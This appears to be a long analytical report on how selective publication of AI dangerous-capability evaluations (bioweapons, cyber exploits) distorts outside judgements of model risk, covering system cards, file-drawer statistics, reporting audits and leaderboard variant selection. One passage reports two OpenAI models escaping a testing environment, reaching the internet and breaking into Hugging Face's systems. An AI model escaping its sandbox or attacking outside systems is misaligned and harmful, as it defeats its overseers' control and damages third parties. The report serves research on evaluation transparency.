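# Inferring AI model risk from selectively reported capability evaluations

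## What do developers publish about dangerous capabilities, and what can they leave out?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The tests discussed here are for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The companies that develop the most advanced models run many of these tests themselves and publish some of the results in a model report (also called a system card or model card), which usually comes out alongside the model. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note that developers base important claims about risk on these results but differ widely in how much they explain about them.

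A developer usually tries more tests, model versions and settings than it reports. The full record is everything it tried, published or not. A selection rule, which may be unwritten, determines which parts of that record become public. Outsiders seldom know the rule, and they have to judge the model's risk from the published results.

### From a test score to a threshold

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is open to vetted users. (Version 5.2 followed in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) The card includes a result from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions, some with images, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Mythos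 5.1 scored 0.58 on the test, while human experts averaged 0.221.

The developer then has to relate that number to a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or a law calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon. A quiz score alone can't show that a model has reached either threshold. Anthropic treats a score at or above the expert average as notable, and weighs it alongside other tests and the opinions of specialists who tried to plan attacks with the model's help. It decided to treat Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged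 that it falls short of CB-2, largely because the specialists found its ideas unoriginal and its plans too optimistic.

A model can score very high on a capability test and still fall well below a developer's upper risk threshold. In one of Anthropic's cyber tests, the model receives a set of known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and has to turn one into a working exploit, which is code that makes the program do what an attacker wants. The test covers 50 kinds of crash, with five attempts at each. Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 of the 250 trials, compared with 131 for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Anthropic still placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of two cyber risk tiers, which is for models that help with known attack techniques but depend on people to complete large operations. The upper tier requires full autonomy and novel methods of attack, which the company had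 not yet seen. The test also leaves out the browser's process sandbox, one of the defences a real attacker would have to get past.

OpenAI's policy sets different thresholds. A model is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI used benchmarks and expert assessment to judge its model GPT-6 Astra against these conditions, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was the company's first model to meet them.

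A result is alarming if it suggests that a dangerous capability is present, as the 245 exploits do, and reassuring if it suggests that the capability is absent. Mythos 5.1 also produced a reassuring result on a test of designing DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, where it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens.

### Where selection enters

Developers cannot run every test before a release, so they choose which to run, often for good reasons. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research skill on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already passed the best human scores on many of them. It retired CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, because models scored so close to the maximum that it was no longer useful for comparing them. It may also skip uplift trials, which are slow and expensive studies of how much a model improves what people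 can do, for models that do not advance the frontier. These decisions save effort but leave readers with fewer results.

The staff then have to decide which version of Heron to test. Training yields many variants, including checkpoints saved along the way and, at some companies, a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse harmful requests. A version that refuses will score badly on a weapons test however capable it is. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer who reports only on models with safeguards in place makes them look less dangerous than they would be once somebody bypasses those safeguards. For this reason, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 for several of its biology scores. A reader has to look closely to learn this, because the summary of the risk chapter states that all its evaluations used the final version, while the biology pages that follow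 contradict it.

A model's results also vary from one attempt to the next. If Heron takes a test eight times, the company has to decide which attempts count and whether to publish the average, the best score or the full spread. In one case, 57 skilled people had already done a task that involves predicting how well RNA sequences perform, and Mythos 5.1 attempted it eight times. Its overall prediction score was higher than those of 90% of the people, and one of its attempts beat the best of them. A report could accurately give either result alone, but readers would get rather different impressions of the model.

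A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort to get its best performance through prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing budget and further training. On ExploitBench, which counts how many of 16 steps towards a full browser exploit a model completes, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 in a single uninterrupted attempt and slightly higher, 12.61, when the software prompted it to keep trying each time it stopped early. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger gap for an older model, Mixtral-8x7B, whose score on a set of science questions rose from 56.7% to 81.3% when only the style of the prompt changed. Heron's developer may have tried a dozen such settings and may report only one of them.

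Developers edit their evaluation results before publishing them, partly to protect commercial secrets and partly for safety, since a detailed account of a model's biological capabilities might help a bioterrorist. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, guidance from an association of leading developers, recommends that companies publish high-level findings and results on public benchmarks. It reserves full threat models and in-depth methods for trusted experts. Companies should keep a model's specific weaknesses to themselves or show them only to those responsible for dealing with the risk.

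Heron may also never get a report. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, so an unreleased model has no card. Its August 2026 risk report, which covers all the company's models together, discussed two that it has no plans to release publicly, called Model 1 and Model 2, but such coverage is at the developer's discretion. Biderman and colleagues noted that for several earlier models that outsiders could not use at all, the only scores in existence were those the developer had decided to publish. If companies hold models back because they are dangerous, readers will lack information about the models they would most want to know about. This is plausible, since Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported such fears among staff at both companies.

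### Not run, withheld, or impossible to read

These gaps look alike to outsiders, but they differ in who knows what. When a developer never ran a test, not even the developer knows the result. Anthropic has no scores for Mythos 5.1 on the AI research tests it dropped, so a disclosure rule could not reveal them.

A withheld result already exists, so whoever holds it could be required to disclose it. Anthropic removed many of its internal measures of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research from the public version of its risk report because it considered them too sensitive. The company says these measures show no sustained doubling of the pace. METR, an independent evaluator that examined Mythos 5.1 before release, also said it had relied in part on a source it could not disclose.

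Developers also publish some results without the details a reader needs to interpret them. A low score could mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers made a weak attempt to draw it out, or that the safeguards were on. McCaslin and colleagues observe that readers often can't tell which from model reports. A test's name can also mislead, because different versions of the test can give different results. Anthropic recently changed its version of the virology test, and the order of two older models flipped. Opus 5 scored 0.59 to Mythos 5's 0.56 on the old version, but 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic considers the differences too small to matter, which is probably right, but readers can judge this for themselves only because the company published both sets of scores.

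Some of the missing results are surely alarming, and developers can have legitimate reasons for withholding them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that when a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may choose to keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little beyond an overall risk level. It adds that some experts want more openness than usual when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability. A company that followed both suggestions would publish much more detail about its reassuring results than about its alarming ones.

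Developers also leave out reassuring results, usually because they seem uninteresting. Anthropic omitted the cyber scores of Fable 5.1, the public version. Its safeguards were triggered on every cyber test and passed the work to an older model, so its scores were almost identical to that model's. Anthropic also intends to drop the DNA-screening test, on which Mythos 5.1 succeeded for only one pathogen in ten, because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work in a laboratory.

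Developers sometimes disclose bad news promptly. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities the day after its staff reached that conclusion. Commercial motives are also hard to infer. Biderman and colleagues write that evaluations "are not just scorecards: they are advertisements," and a high score for hacking may worry a regulator while attracting a security firm.

### The file drawer

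Researchers in other sciences have long called this the file drawer problem. In *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results*, Rosenthal (1979) started from the fact that nobody can tell how many studies researchers in a field have run but never reported. In the worst case he described, the effect does not exist, journals publish only the roughly 5% of studies that reach significance by chance, and the other 95% stay in file drawers. He also offered a way to calculate how many unreported null results it would take to overturn a published finding. For AI models, the file drawer is the set of results that a developer obtained but did not publish. It does not include tests that nobody ran, so publishing those results would not reveal the missing tests.

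Unpublished results distort the record when they are left out because of what they show. Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, defines publication bias as occurring when a study's chance of reaching the literature depends on its results. He lists fourteen steps between carrying out a study and its data appearing in a later analysis, from recording the data to a stranger finding the paper, and notes that people make decisions at every step. He writes S(Z) for the probability that a study with result Z gets through, where Z measures how far the result lies from "no effect" in units of its expected random error. The published studies are a random sample of all the studies only if S is the same for every Z.

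Scargle works through Rosenthal's worst case with 1,000 studies of an effect that does not exist, so the true average of Z is zero. Fifty studies exceed the usual cutoff of 1.645 by chance and are published, with an average Z of about 2.06. An analyst who pools those fifty and treats them as a fair sample will calculate odds of about 1 in 10^48 that the effect is due to chance. The 950 unpublished studies are also a biased sample, with an average Z of about −0.11, because the selection removed the high values.

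The same arithmetic applies to Heron. Suppose the developer tried a hacking test in ten settings and got success rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 50%, for an average of 27.5%. If a disk failure destroys five of the ten results at random, the average of the rest will be noisier but still right in expectation. If the developer instead withholds every result above 25%, readers see an average of 15% and a best score of 25%, half the true maximum. More testing under the same rule would only show readers more scores of 25% or lower. Even the disk failure would lower the maximum, to about 46% on average. For misuse, the maximum may be the most relevant number, because an attacker can pick whichever setting works best.

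Scargle illustrates the problem with selectively reported evidence through an old story. Sailors who had survived shipwrecks hung their portraits in a temple on Samothrace to thank the god who had saved them. When somebody cited the portraits as proof that the gods intervene in human affairs, Diagoras of Melos asked where the portraits of the drowned sailors were.

In medicine, people know which way selection tends to run. A Cochrane review, quoted in the University of Texas at Austin's *COMMON MISTEAKS*, concluded that clinical trials that find an effect are published more often and sooner than those that do not. Scargle still regarded the exact form of the selection function S as unknowable. Readers of model reports know even less, because secrecy about hazards, marketing, and lack of interest in dull results bias what gets published in different directions. The published scores could understate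 or overstate what a model can do, and readers cannot tell which from the scores alone.

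## How much is missing from published reports, and which results go missing?

Several groups have recorded what developers' publications leave out, and their findings vary greatly by developer. In 2025, reports on even some of the better-documented biological tests omitted about half of the details that outside experts had asked for, and most Chinese models have no published safety results.

### Gaps in the most detailed reports

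*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that all three authors helped write. The reports were among the most detailed of their time. The companies published them before STREAM existed, so a missing item does not mean that a company broke a promise.

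For most of the tests, two of the authors separately judged whether the developer had satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all. Because time was short, only one made the first assessment of Google's report. All three then reviewed the judgements, settled any disagreements and sent the verdicts to the companies' safety teams for comment. For 16 of the 23 criteria, they found at least one report that complied at least partly, and for eight of those, at least one that complied fully. Reporting on individual tests was much less complete. OpenAI met, at least partly, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19.

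None of the companies met the remaining seven criteria. They did not publish example questions from their chemical and biological tests, fully describe their elicitation, or state which results would have changed their conclusions. Anthropic, for instance, reported results on a private set of 33 questions about bioweapons without including a sample question, so readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or work out a plan.

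The most awkward of these gaps for someone judging risk is the lack of any stated condition for changing the verdict. Anthropic gave thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how they would combine into an overall judgement. OpenAI had settled on indicative thresholds internally. A reader who sees a high score next to a reassuring conclusion can't tell whether any score would have alarmed the company.

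In two cases Reed and colleagues could fill a gap from other sources, and both times the results became more worrying. Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro on six tests only with its own other models. Once the researchers added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. (The humans had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison flatters the model.)

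OpenAI had used an easier format of the same virology test, in which the model picks one answer, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format gave o3 a higher score but didn't show its improvement over o1.

The authors picked these two examples to make a point, so they can't establish a trend. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation when OpenAI's report came out, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supplied the human virology scores that Google left out. But the examples show that a developer can publish all of a model's scores and still make it look safer by leaving out what a reader would compare them with.

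The comparison measures how well developers explained the tests they reported. No criterion requires them to list every test they ran, so a developer could get full marks for every test in its report and still have omitted the one with the most alarming result. Reed and colleagues also excluded uplift trials and red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from a model, because the standard does not cover them.

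Their impression was that reports were getting more detailed, and some are now very long. The GPT-6 Astra report is about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a site that indexes 28 reports up to September 2026 so that people can compare them and look for gaps. Sixteen of the 28 come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Companies still differ widely. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI came first for risk assessment because it had a broader set of tests and worked with outside testers, and Anthropic came first overall. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got failing grades. These grades help readers decide which companies' reports to trust more, but they cover governance and technical research as well as testing, and they can't be used to work out how many results a particular report is missing.

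### Models with no published results

The technology research firm SemiAnalysis instead started from a list of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, the firm could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases (3.6%). The result was available by launch in only nine of those cases. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models. For the remaining 13, the company had apparently disclosed something about safety, but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

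The 3.6% may make reporting look worse than it was. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, so the list probably includes many minor versions that nobody would expect to be dangerous. It also goes back to 2021, when hardly any developers published tests of dangerous capabilities. But a "safety result" can include tests for offensive content, so the share with published results on weapons or hacking may be even lower. The nine results available at launch are perhaps the most telling figure, because a developer that has released a model's weights for download can't take them back if a later test turns out badly.

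SemiAnalysis could not tell how many of the 813 models had been tested privately. The same uncertainty arises for individual models. *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, noted that the system card for DeepSeek's v3.2 didn't mention any pre-release safety tests, but acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run some and chosen not to share them.

Meta said that it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber capabilities, but it did not share the results. Amazon likewise said that it had done some red-teaming of its Nova models, but it published no findings. In these cases, readers know that unpublished results exist and roughly which topics they cover, but not whether they are alarming.

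Outside testers also leave out information. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute, has found high risks in some Chinese models. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, the institute has withheld the models' names from most of its published results. In July 2025 it released ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, placing nine at medium risk. These results show that worrying findings are fairly common among well-known models, but someone deciding whether to use or regulate a particular model usually can't tell whether the findings apply to it.

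CAICT has also been selective about topics. Its benchmark covers topics such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", but ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* noted that the update for the first quarter of 2025 contained results only on hallucination (models making things up).

### Topics that developers stopped reporting

These counts don't explain why anything is missing. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) combined a much larger count with interviews, which let them ask why. They covered seven social impact topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content, but excluded biosecurity tests. An earlier audit, the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, scored 14 models on 100 indicators of openness but covered risk evaluations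 only in broad terms.

The researchers collected 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model, and 248 sources from after release, most of them by outsiders. They scored each for detail from 0 to 3, giving 0 for no reported evaluation of the topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to make sense of the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64.

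Part of that gap arises because the researchers found the outside studies by searching for the seven topics. Those studies were therefore almost certain to cover at least one topic in some depth, whereas a developer's report was counted even if it covered none. The developers' low score is still informative, because an average below 1 means that the typical entry was a vague mention or nothing. Only 8% of the developers' reports contained anything about data and moderation labour, and outsiders could rarely supply the missing information because only the developers have it.

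The changes over time are more informative than the overall averages. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for the four models in the sample released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Developers had shown that they could estimate energy use and emissions, so a lack of methods can't explain the fall. Meta reported in detail on bias and harm for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned such evaluations only vaguely for its most recent release.

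Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers in September 2025. One, from a company, called the environment a touchy subject and said that firms "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything." Another said that in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay." Other interviewees gave practical reasons: they had no good way to measure some of the topics, designing new methods took a lot of time, and they lacked staff.

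Ten anonymous interviews are a small sample, and none of the questions concerned weapons or hacking. But the study suggests a useful check, which is to look for topics that a company reported for one model and dropped for the next. The earlier report shows that the company was once able and willing to report the topic. It may still have an innocent reason for dropping it, as Anthropic did when it retired tests on which its models had reached the maximum score.

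### Why hide a result, and why publicise one?

An alarming result about a dangerous capability can embarrass a developer and delay a release. In June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of safety and national security concerns, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The article did not trace the dispute to any published test score, so it shows only that a reputation for danger can delay a product. A developer watching that debate would have had a reason not to publish its next alarming score.

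Regulation and liability also give developers reasons to withhold bad results. Reuel and colleagues concluded that developers' reporting is weak where bad findings could bring reputational or regulatory trouble, and they proposed legal safe harbours to reduce the fear of disclosure. One interviewee also said that companies run evaluations for compliance and to reduce their own risk, so that they can make an informed decision. A company can get all of these benefits without publishing the results. This is decent evidence that the incentive exists, but it is not a documented case of a developer withholding a bad score on a weapons test.

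Developers also publicise alarming news. *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped from a testing environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident reflected badly on OpenAI's control over its tests, but the company may have had little choice about disclosing it, since Hugging Face was investigating the attack and also spoke publicly about it. OpenAI's prompt announcement that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra is a better example of voluntary disclosure, because its own staff made the finding.

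Such news can influence policy. In *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, Hashim reports that Representative Lori Trahan called the Hugging Face attack a "preview of the catastrophic risk this technology can pose" when she and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a bill on frontier AI in the US Congress. The bill would require developers to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, with heavier duties for larger companies. A developer that wanted such rules, or wanted to warn the public, would have reason to publish alarming results. OpenAI's disclosure helped the bill's supporters, but this does not show that OpenAI made it for that purpose.

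Marketing motives are harder to establish, because companies seldom admit to them, but the interviews show that commercial considerations affect which evaluations are run. One participant said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said that toxic output gets a lot of attention because business customers worry about their reputations. The sales motive favours reassuring results on toxicity, but for coding or hacking tests it could easily favour impressive results, which are also the alarming ones.

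Some reasons for withholding information apply whether the results are good or bad. Reed and colleagues suggested that developers may hold back test questions for security reasons, or to keep them out of future training data, since a model that has seen the questions can score well without having the ability. Developers may also omit elicitation details because these would help attackers or have commercial value. These explanations are guesses, though plausible ones. Reed and colleagues also noted that companies sometimes test under severe deadlines before a release.

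Chinese labs may publish few safety tests because they lack computing power. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of discussions around an AI conference in Shanghai, reports that several people there argued that US chip restrictions leave Chinese labs with fewer resources for safety tests, though such people have an interest in blaming the restrictions. It also reports that the leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority, which would lead them to publish few tests even if they had plenty of chips.

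The important difference between motives for withholding a result is whether they depend on the result. A company that runs out of time before a test can't have been influenced by the score, though it may have postponed the tests it expected to go badly. A company has reason to protect a trade secret about prompting whatever the score. Security concerns often do depend on the result, since they mostly justify withholding alarming ones. A responsible developer's report can therefore be skewed in the same direction as one from a developer trying to hide alarming results.

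Nearly all of these motives could explain why Meta did not report the results of the Llama 4 tests. The results might have been alarming, so reassuring that the company thought them dull, or full of details it considered sensitive. Knowing that the tests took place does little to show which explanation is right.

### A statistical search for strategic reporting

Another approach is to look for the effects of selection in the scores themselves. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a common scale for models that had taken different tests. They assumed that each model m has a single level of capability, C, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The expected score is then

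score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and on the resulting scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

They then checked whether models look better on the benchmarks that developers report. They put a benchmark in the "optimized-for" group if any of eight leading developers had ever publicly reported a score on it, and kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. This left nine benchmarks in the optimized-for group, and they chose ten for the other group. If developers train their models for the benchmarks they report, or report the ones on which their models happen to do well, the optimized-for group should give higher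 estimates of capability.

It did, by 0.12 units on average, which is between two and three months of progress at the usual rate. To find out how large a gap chance alone would produce, Ho and colleagues repeatedly divided the benchmarks into two groups at random and measured the difference each time. They did this with different benchmarks as the fixed reference point of the scale. Depending on that choice, the p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large under random division) ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. They concluded that they had no statistically significant evidence of developers optimising for benchmarks or reporting scores strategically.

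This is mildly reassuring about general benchmarks, and the method is a clever one. But with only 19 benchmarks a modest effect could easily go undetected, and the gap did lean in the direction that strategic reporting would produce. The grouping is also coarse. If one company published a score on a benchmark and seven others hid theirs, the benchmark still counted as reported. The test could pick up a general tendency to favour flattering benchmarks, but hardly a decision by one developer to drop one bad result. (Google DeepMind paid for the work and employs two of its authors, which is worth knowing, though the code is public.)

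The test provides very little evidence about dangerous capabilities, because nearly all the benchmarks measure skills such as mathematics, programming, general knowledge and reasoning. Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, is the closest to a dangerous-capability test on the list, and no benchmark on the list measures help with biological weapons. The method also requires scores for benchmarks that developers did not report. Outsiders can produce those scores for a public mathematics test by running the model themselves. They usually can't do this for a developer's private weapons questions, and they are even less likely to be able to test a version of the model without its safeguards.

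Incentives also differ by subject. Every developer wants a high score in mathematics, so selective reporting should push published scores upwards, and it makes sense to look for inflated scores. With hacking or virology, one developer may hide high scores to avoid a delay while another publicizes them. These two kinds of selection could cancel out in an average over several companies and leave no gap to find, even if every company were highly selective about which results it published.

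### Amounts without values

All of these audits compare publications with the auditors' own list of criteria, topics or model releases. They can establish which items are absent, which companies omit the most and whether reporting is getting better or worse. Where the list consists of tests or results, the count of missing items is a minimum, because the auditors can't list a test they have never heard of. Even outside reviewers who see more of the record sometimes have to redact what they publish.

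An audit can't show what the missing results would have been. Even if all 31 Chinese models with a matched result had looked harmless, the other 826 could all be harmless too, or all have a dangerous capability, so the share of dangerous models could be anywhere from zero to 96%. Nobody believes either extreme, but the reasons for preferring a figure in between, such as the age and size of the models or how similar systems performed elsewhere, come from outside the audit.

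How much information is lost depends on which results are omitted as well as how many. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked them. Rankings on capability benchmarks tended to agree even when the benchmarks were supposed to measure different things, such as knowledge and reasoning, so a reader can often use one capability result to guess at another. Rankings on safety benchmarks, which cover matters such as bias and refusal, often agreed only weakly even when the benchmarks shared a label, so a published safety score may be a poor guide to an omitted one. It is an open question which of these patterns tests of weapons knowledge would follow.

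The same study also gives a reason to doubt that a reported evaluation covers the risk it is meant to measure. Recent commercial model releases often include just one benchmark for bias, the accuracy score on a question set called BBQ. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on this score are closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. An auditor would record bias as covered, although the score may reflect the model's reasoning ability more than its bias.

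## How far does choosing among runs or model variants move a score?

A developer can mislead readers with an accurately reported score by running the same test several times and publishing only the lowest or highest result. The lowest usually understates the model's ability, and the highest usually overstates it. The expected error depends on the number of runs, how noisy each one was and how closely they resembled one another.

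### The lowest of ten honest scores

Suppose a model called Heron can solve 40% of hacking tasks of a certain kind, and its developer tests it on 50 of them. The number it solves will vary around 20, because it may get an unusually hard batch or fail a task it would normally solve. The standard error, the typical size of this variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a model with a true success rate p on a test of n tasks. For Heron, it is √(0.4 × 0.6/50), or 6.9 percentage points.

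The expected score from a single run is still 40%. The lowest of ten runs has a lower expected score, because a run seldom comes last without some bad luck. If the runs are independent and the scores follow a bell curve, the expected extremes of k runs are

lowest = true score − c(k) × standard error

highest = true score + c(k) × standard error,

where c(k) is the average value of the largest of k random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten runs c is 1.54, so the lowest score should be near 29%, and the highest near 51%.

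Suppose the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores 35% or more. Heron's true ability is above that threshold, but a single run has about a 24% chance of scoring below it. With ten independent runs, the chance that at least one scores below it is 93%. The developer could publish that run, describe the test correctly and conclude that Heron doesn't need the safeguards.

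The bias arises whenever scores vary, whether or not they follow a bell curve. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof for the highest score. Let F(x) be the probability that one score is at most x. The probability that all N independent scores are at most x is F(x) raised to the power N, which is smaller than F(x) unless F(x) is 0 or 1. The highest score is therefore more likely than a single score to exceed x, so its average is higher. By the same reasoning, the lowest score has a lower average than a single score.

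| Runs | c(k) | Expected lowest score, independent runs | Expected lowest score, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 36.1% | 37.2% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 31.9% | 34.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 29.3% | 32.5% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 26.2% | 30.2% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 24.4% | 29.0% |

The expected minimum falls fastest over the first few runs. Going from one run to five lowers it by about eight points, and it takes another 45 runs to lower it by about as much again. A longer test makes this effect much smaller. With 500 tasks instead of 50, the standard error falls to 2.2 points and the lowest of ten independent runs should be near 36.6%, which is above the threshold.

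### Runs that share their luck

Ten runs of a model are rarely independent. If they all use the same 50 tasks and those tasks happen to be hard, all ten scores will be low. Variants of a model also tend to fail on the same questions, because they share most of their training.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, represent this by dividing the luck in each variant's score into a part shared by all the variants and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers all the scores together, so choosing among them can't exploit it. Only the variant's own part affects the gap between the average and the extreme. If ρ is the correlation between any two scores, that part has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ) times the standard error. At a correlation of 0.5, the expected drop for Heron's ten runs shrinks from 10.7 points to 7.5, and the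 lowest score should be about 32.5%, which is still below 35%.

The right value of ρ is hard to determine, even with all the data. Yang and Chen examined five variants of a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on two benchmarks: GSM8K, with 1,319 mathematics problems, and MMLU, with 14,042 questions on many subjects. When they pooled all the questions, the variants' answers had a correlation of about 0.90. But for a leaderboard that averages the two benchmark scores, the correlation between the variants' averages was only 0.46. Such a leaderboard gives both benchmarks equal weight, so GSM8K, which is smaller and much noisier, accounted for 91% of the random variation in the average, and the variants agreed less on GSM8K than on MMLU.

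The correlation rose to 0.92 when the researchers treated MMLU's subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the random sample. In Heron's case, ten variants with a correlation of 0.46 would have an expected minimum of 32.2%, which is below the threshold, while ten with a correlation of 0.92 would have one of 37.0%, which is above it. Outsiders can't calculate the correlation for variants they have never seen, so Yang and Chen offer a sensitivity curve instead of a single correction. The curve shows how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand at each possible correlation.

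### Meta's 27 private variants

The best-documented case of choosing among variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings. A model should win about 64% of its contests against one rated 100 points lower, and about 52% against one rated 17 points lower.

Singh and colleagues found that some companies were testing many unreleased models on the site under code names and did not have to publish the scores. The researchers collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025, usually asking the anonymous models who had trained them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. Another 16 Meta variants on the site's image leaderboard brought the company's total to 43. Models can be wrong about who trained them,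 and several of the site's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. But LMArena, the company that ran the site, did not dispute the count in its reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

The researchers couldn't see the private variants' scores, so nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how much Meta gained. Instead, the researchers ran a simulation that drew the variants' ratings from a bell curve centred on 1,200 and kept the highest, repeating this 100 times for each number of variants. The paper's main text reports that testing ten variants raised the best rating by about 100 points. In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because the weaker family's developer could choose among several variants while its rival could submit only one.

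LMArena objected, correctly, that the researchers had chosen the spread of the bell curve arbitrarily and that this choice determined the answer. An average gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. An appendix to the same paper gives a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, which implies a standard deviation of 27. Neither value came from measurements of real private variants.

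The researchers, several of whom worked at Cohere, also ran live tests with Cohere's models. The paper discloses that Cohere competes on the leaderboard. They submitted the same version of Aya-Vision-8B twice under different names. One copy got 1,069 points and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B got 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

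LMArena replied that the results for the identical copies were within the expected error, quoting ranges of ±27 for one and about ±20 for the other. A gap of that size between two copies is normal chance variation, but this does not fully answer the criticism, because a provider that can discard the lower score benefits from chance. With errors of this size, publishing the higher of two scores from identical models would add about seven points on average.

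LMArena and Singh and colleagues disagree much less about the effect of luck than their headline numbers suggest. LMArena estimated that 50 private tests would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' appendix puts the gain from 50 identical variants at 17.7 points, but it uses an approximation, √(2 ln N), that is too large for small numbers of variants. For 50 variants, the exact factor is 2.25, not 2.80, which lowers the estimate to about 14 points. With a gain of 11 or 14 points, the lucky model would win about 52% of its contests against an equally good model.

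A much larger gain requires real differences between the variants. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the appendix's example, and each has received 3,000 votes. The best score among 50 variants would then be about 47 points above the family's average, but about 43 of those points would reflect a better model and only four would be luck. Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as bias. That makes sense for comparing companies that had different numbers of tries, but it exaggerates the error in the winning model's own score. LMArena argued that helping providers find their best model is good, which is reasonable if they then release that model.

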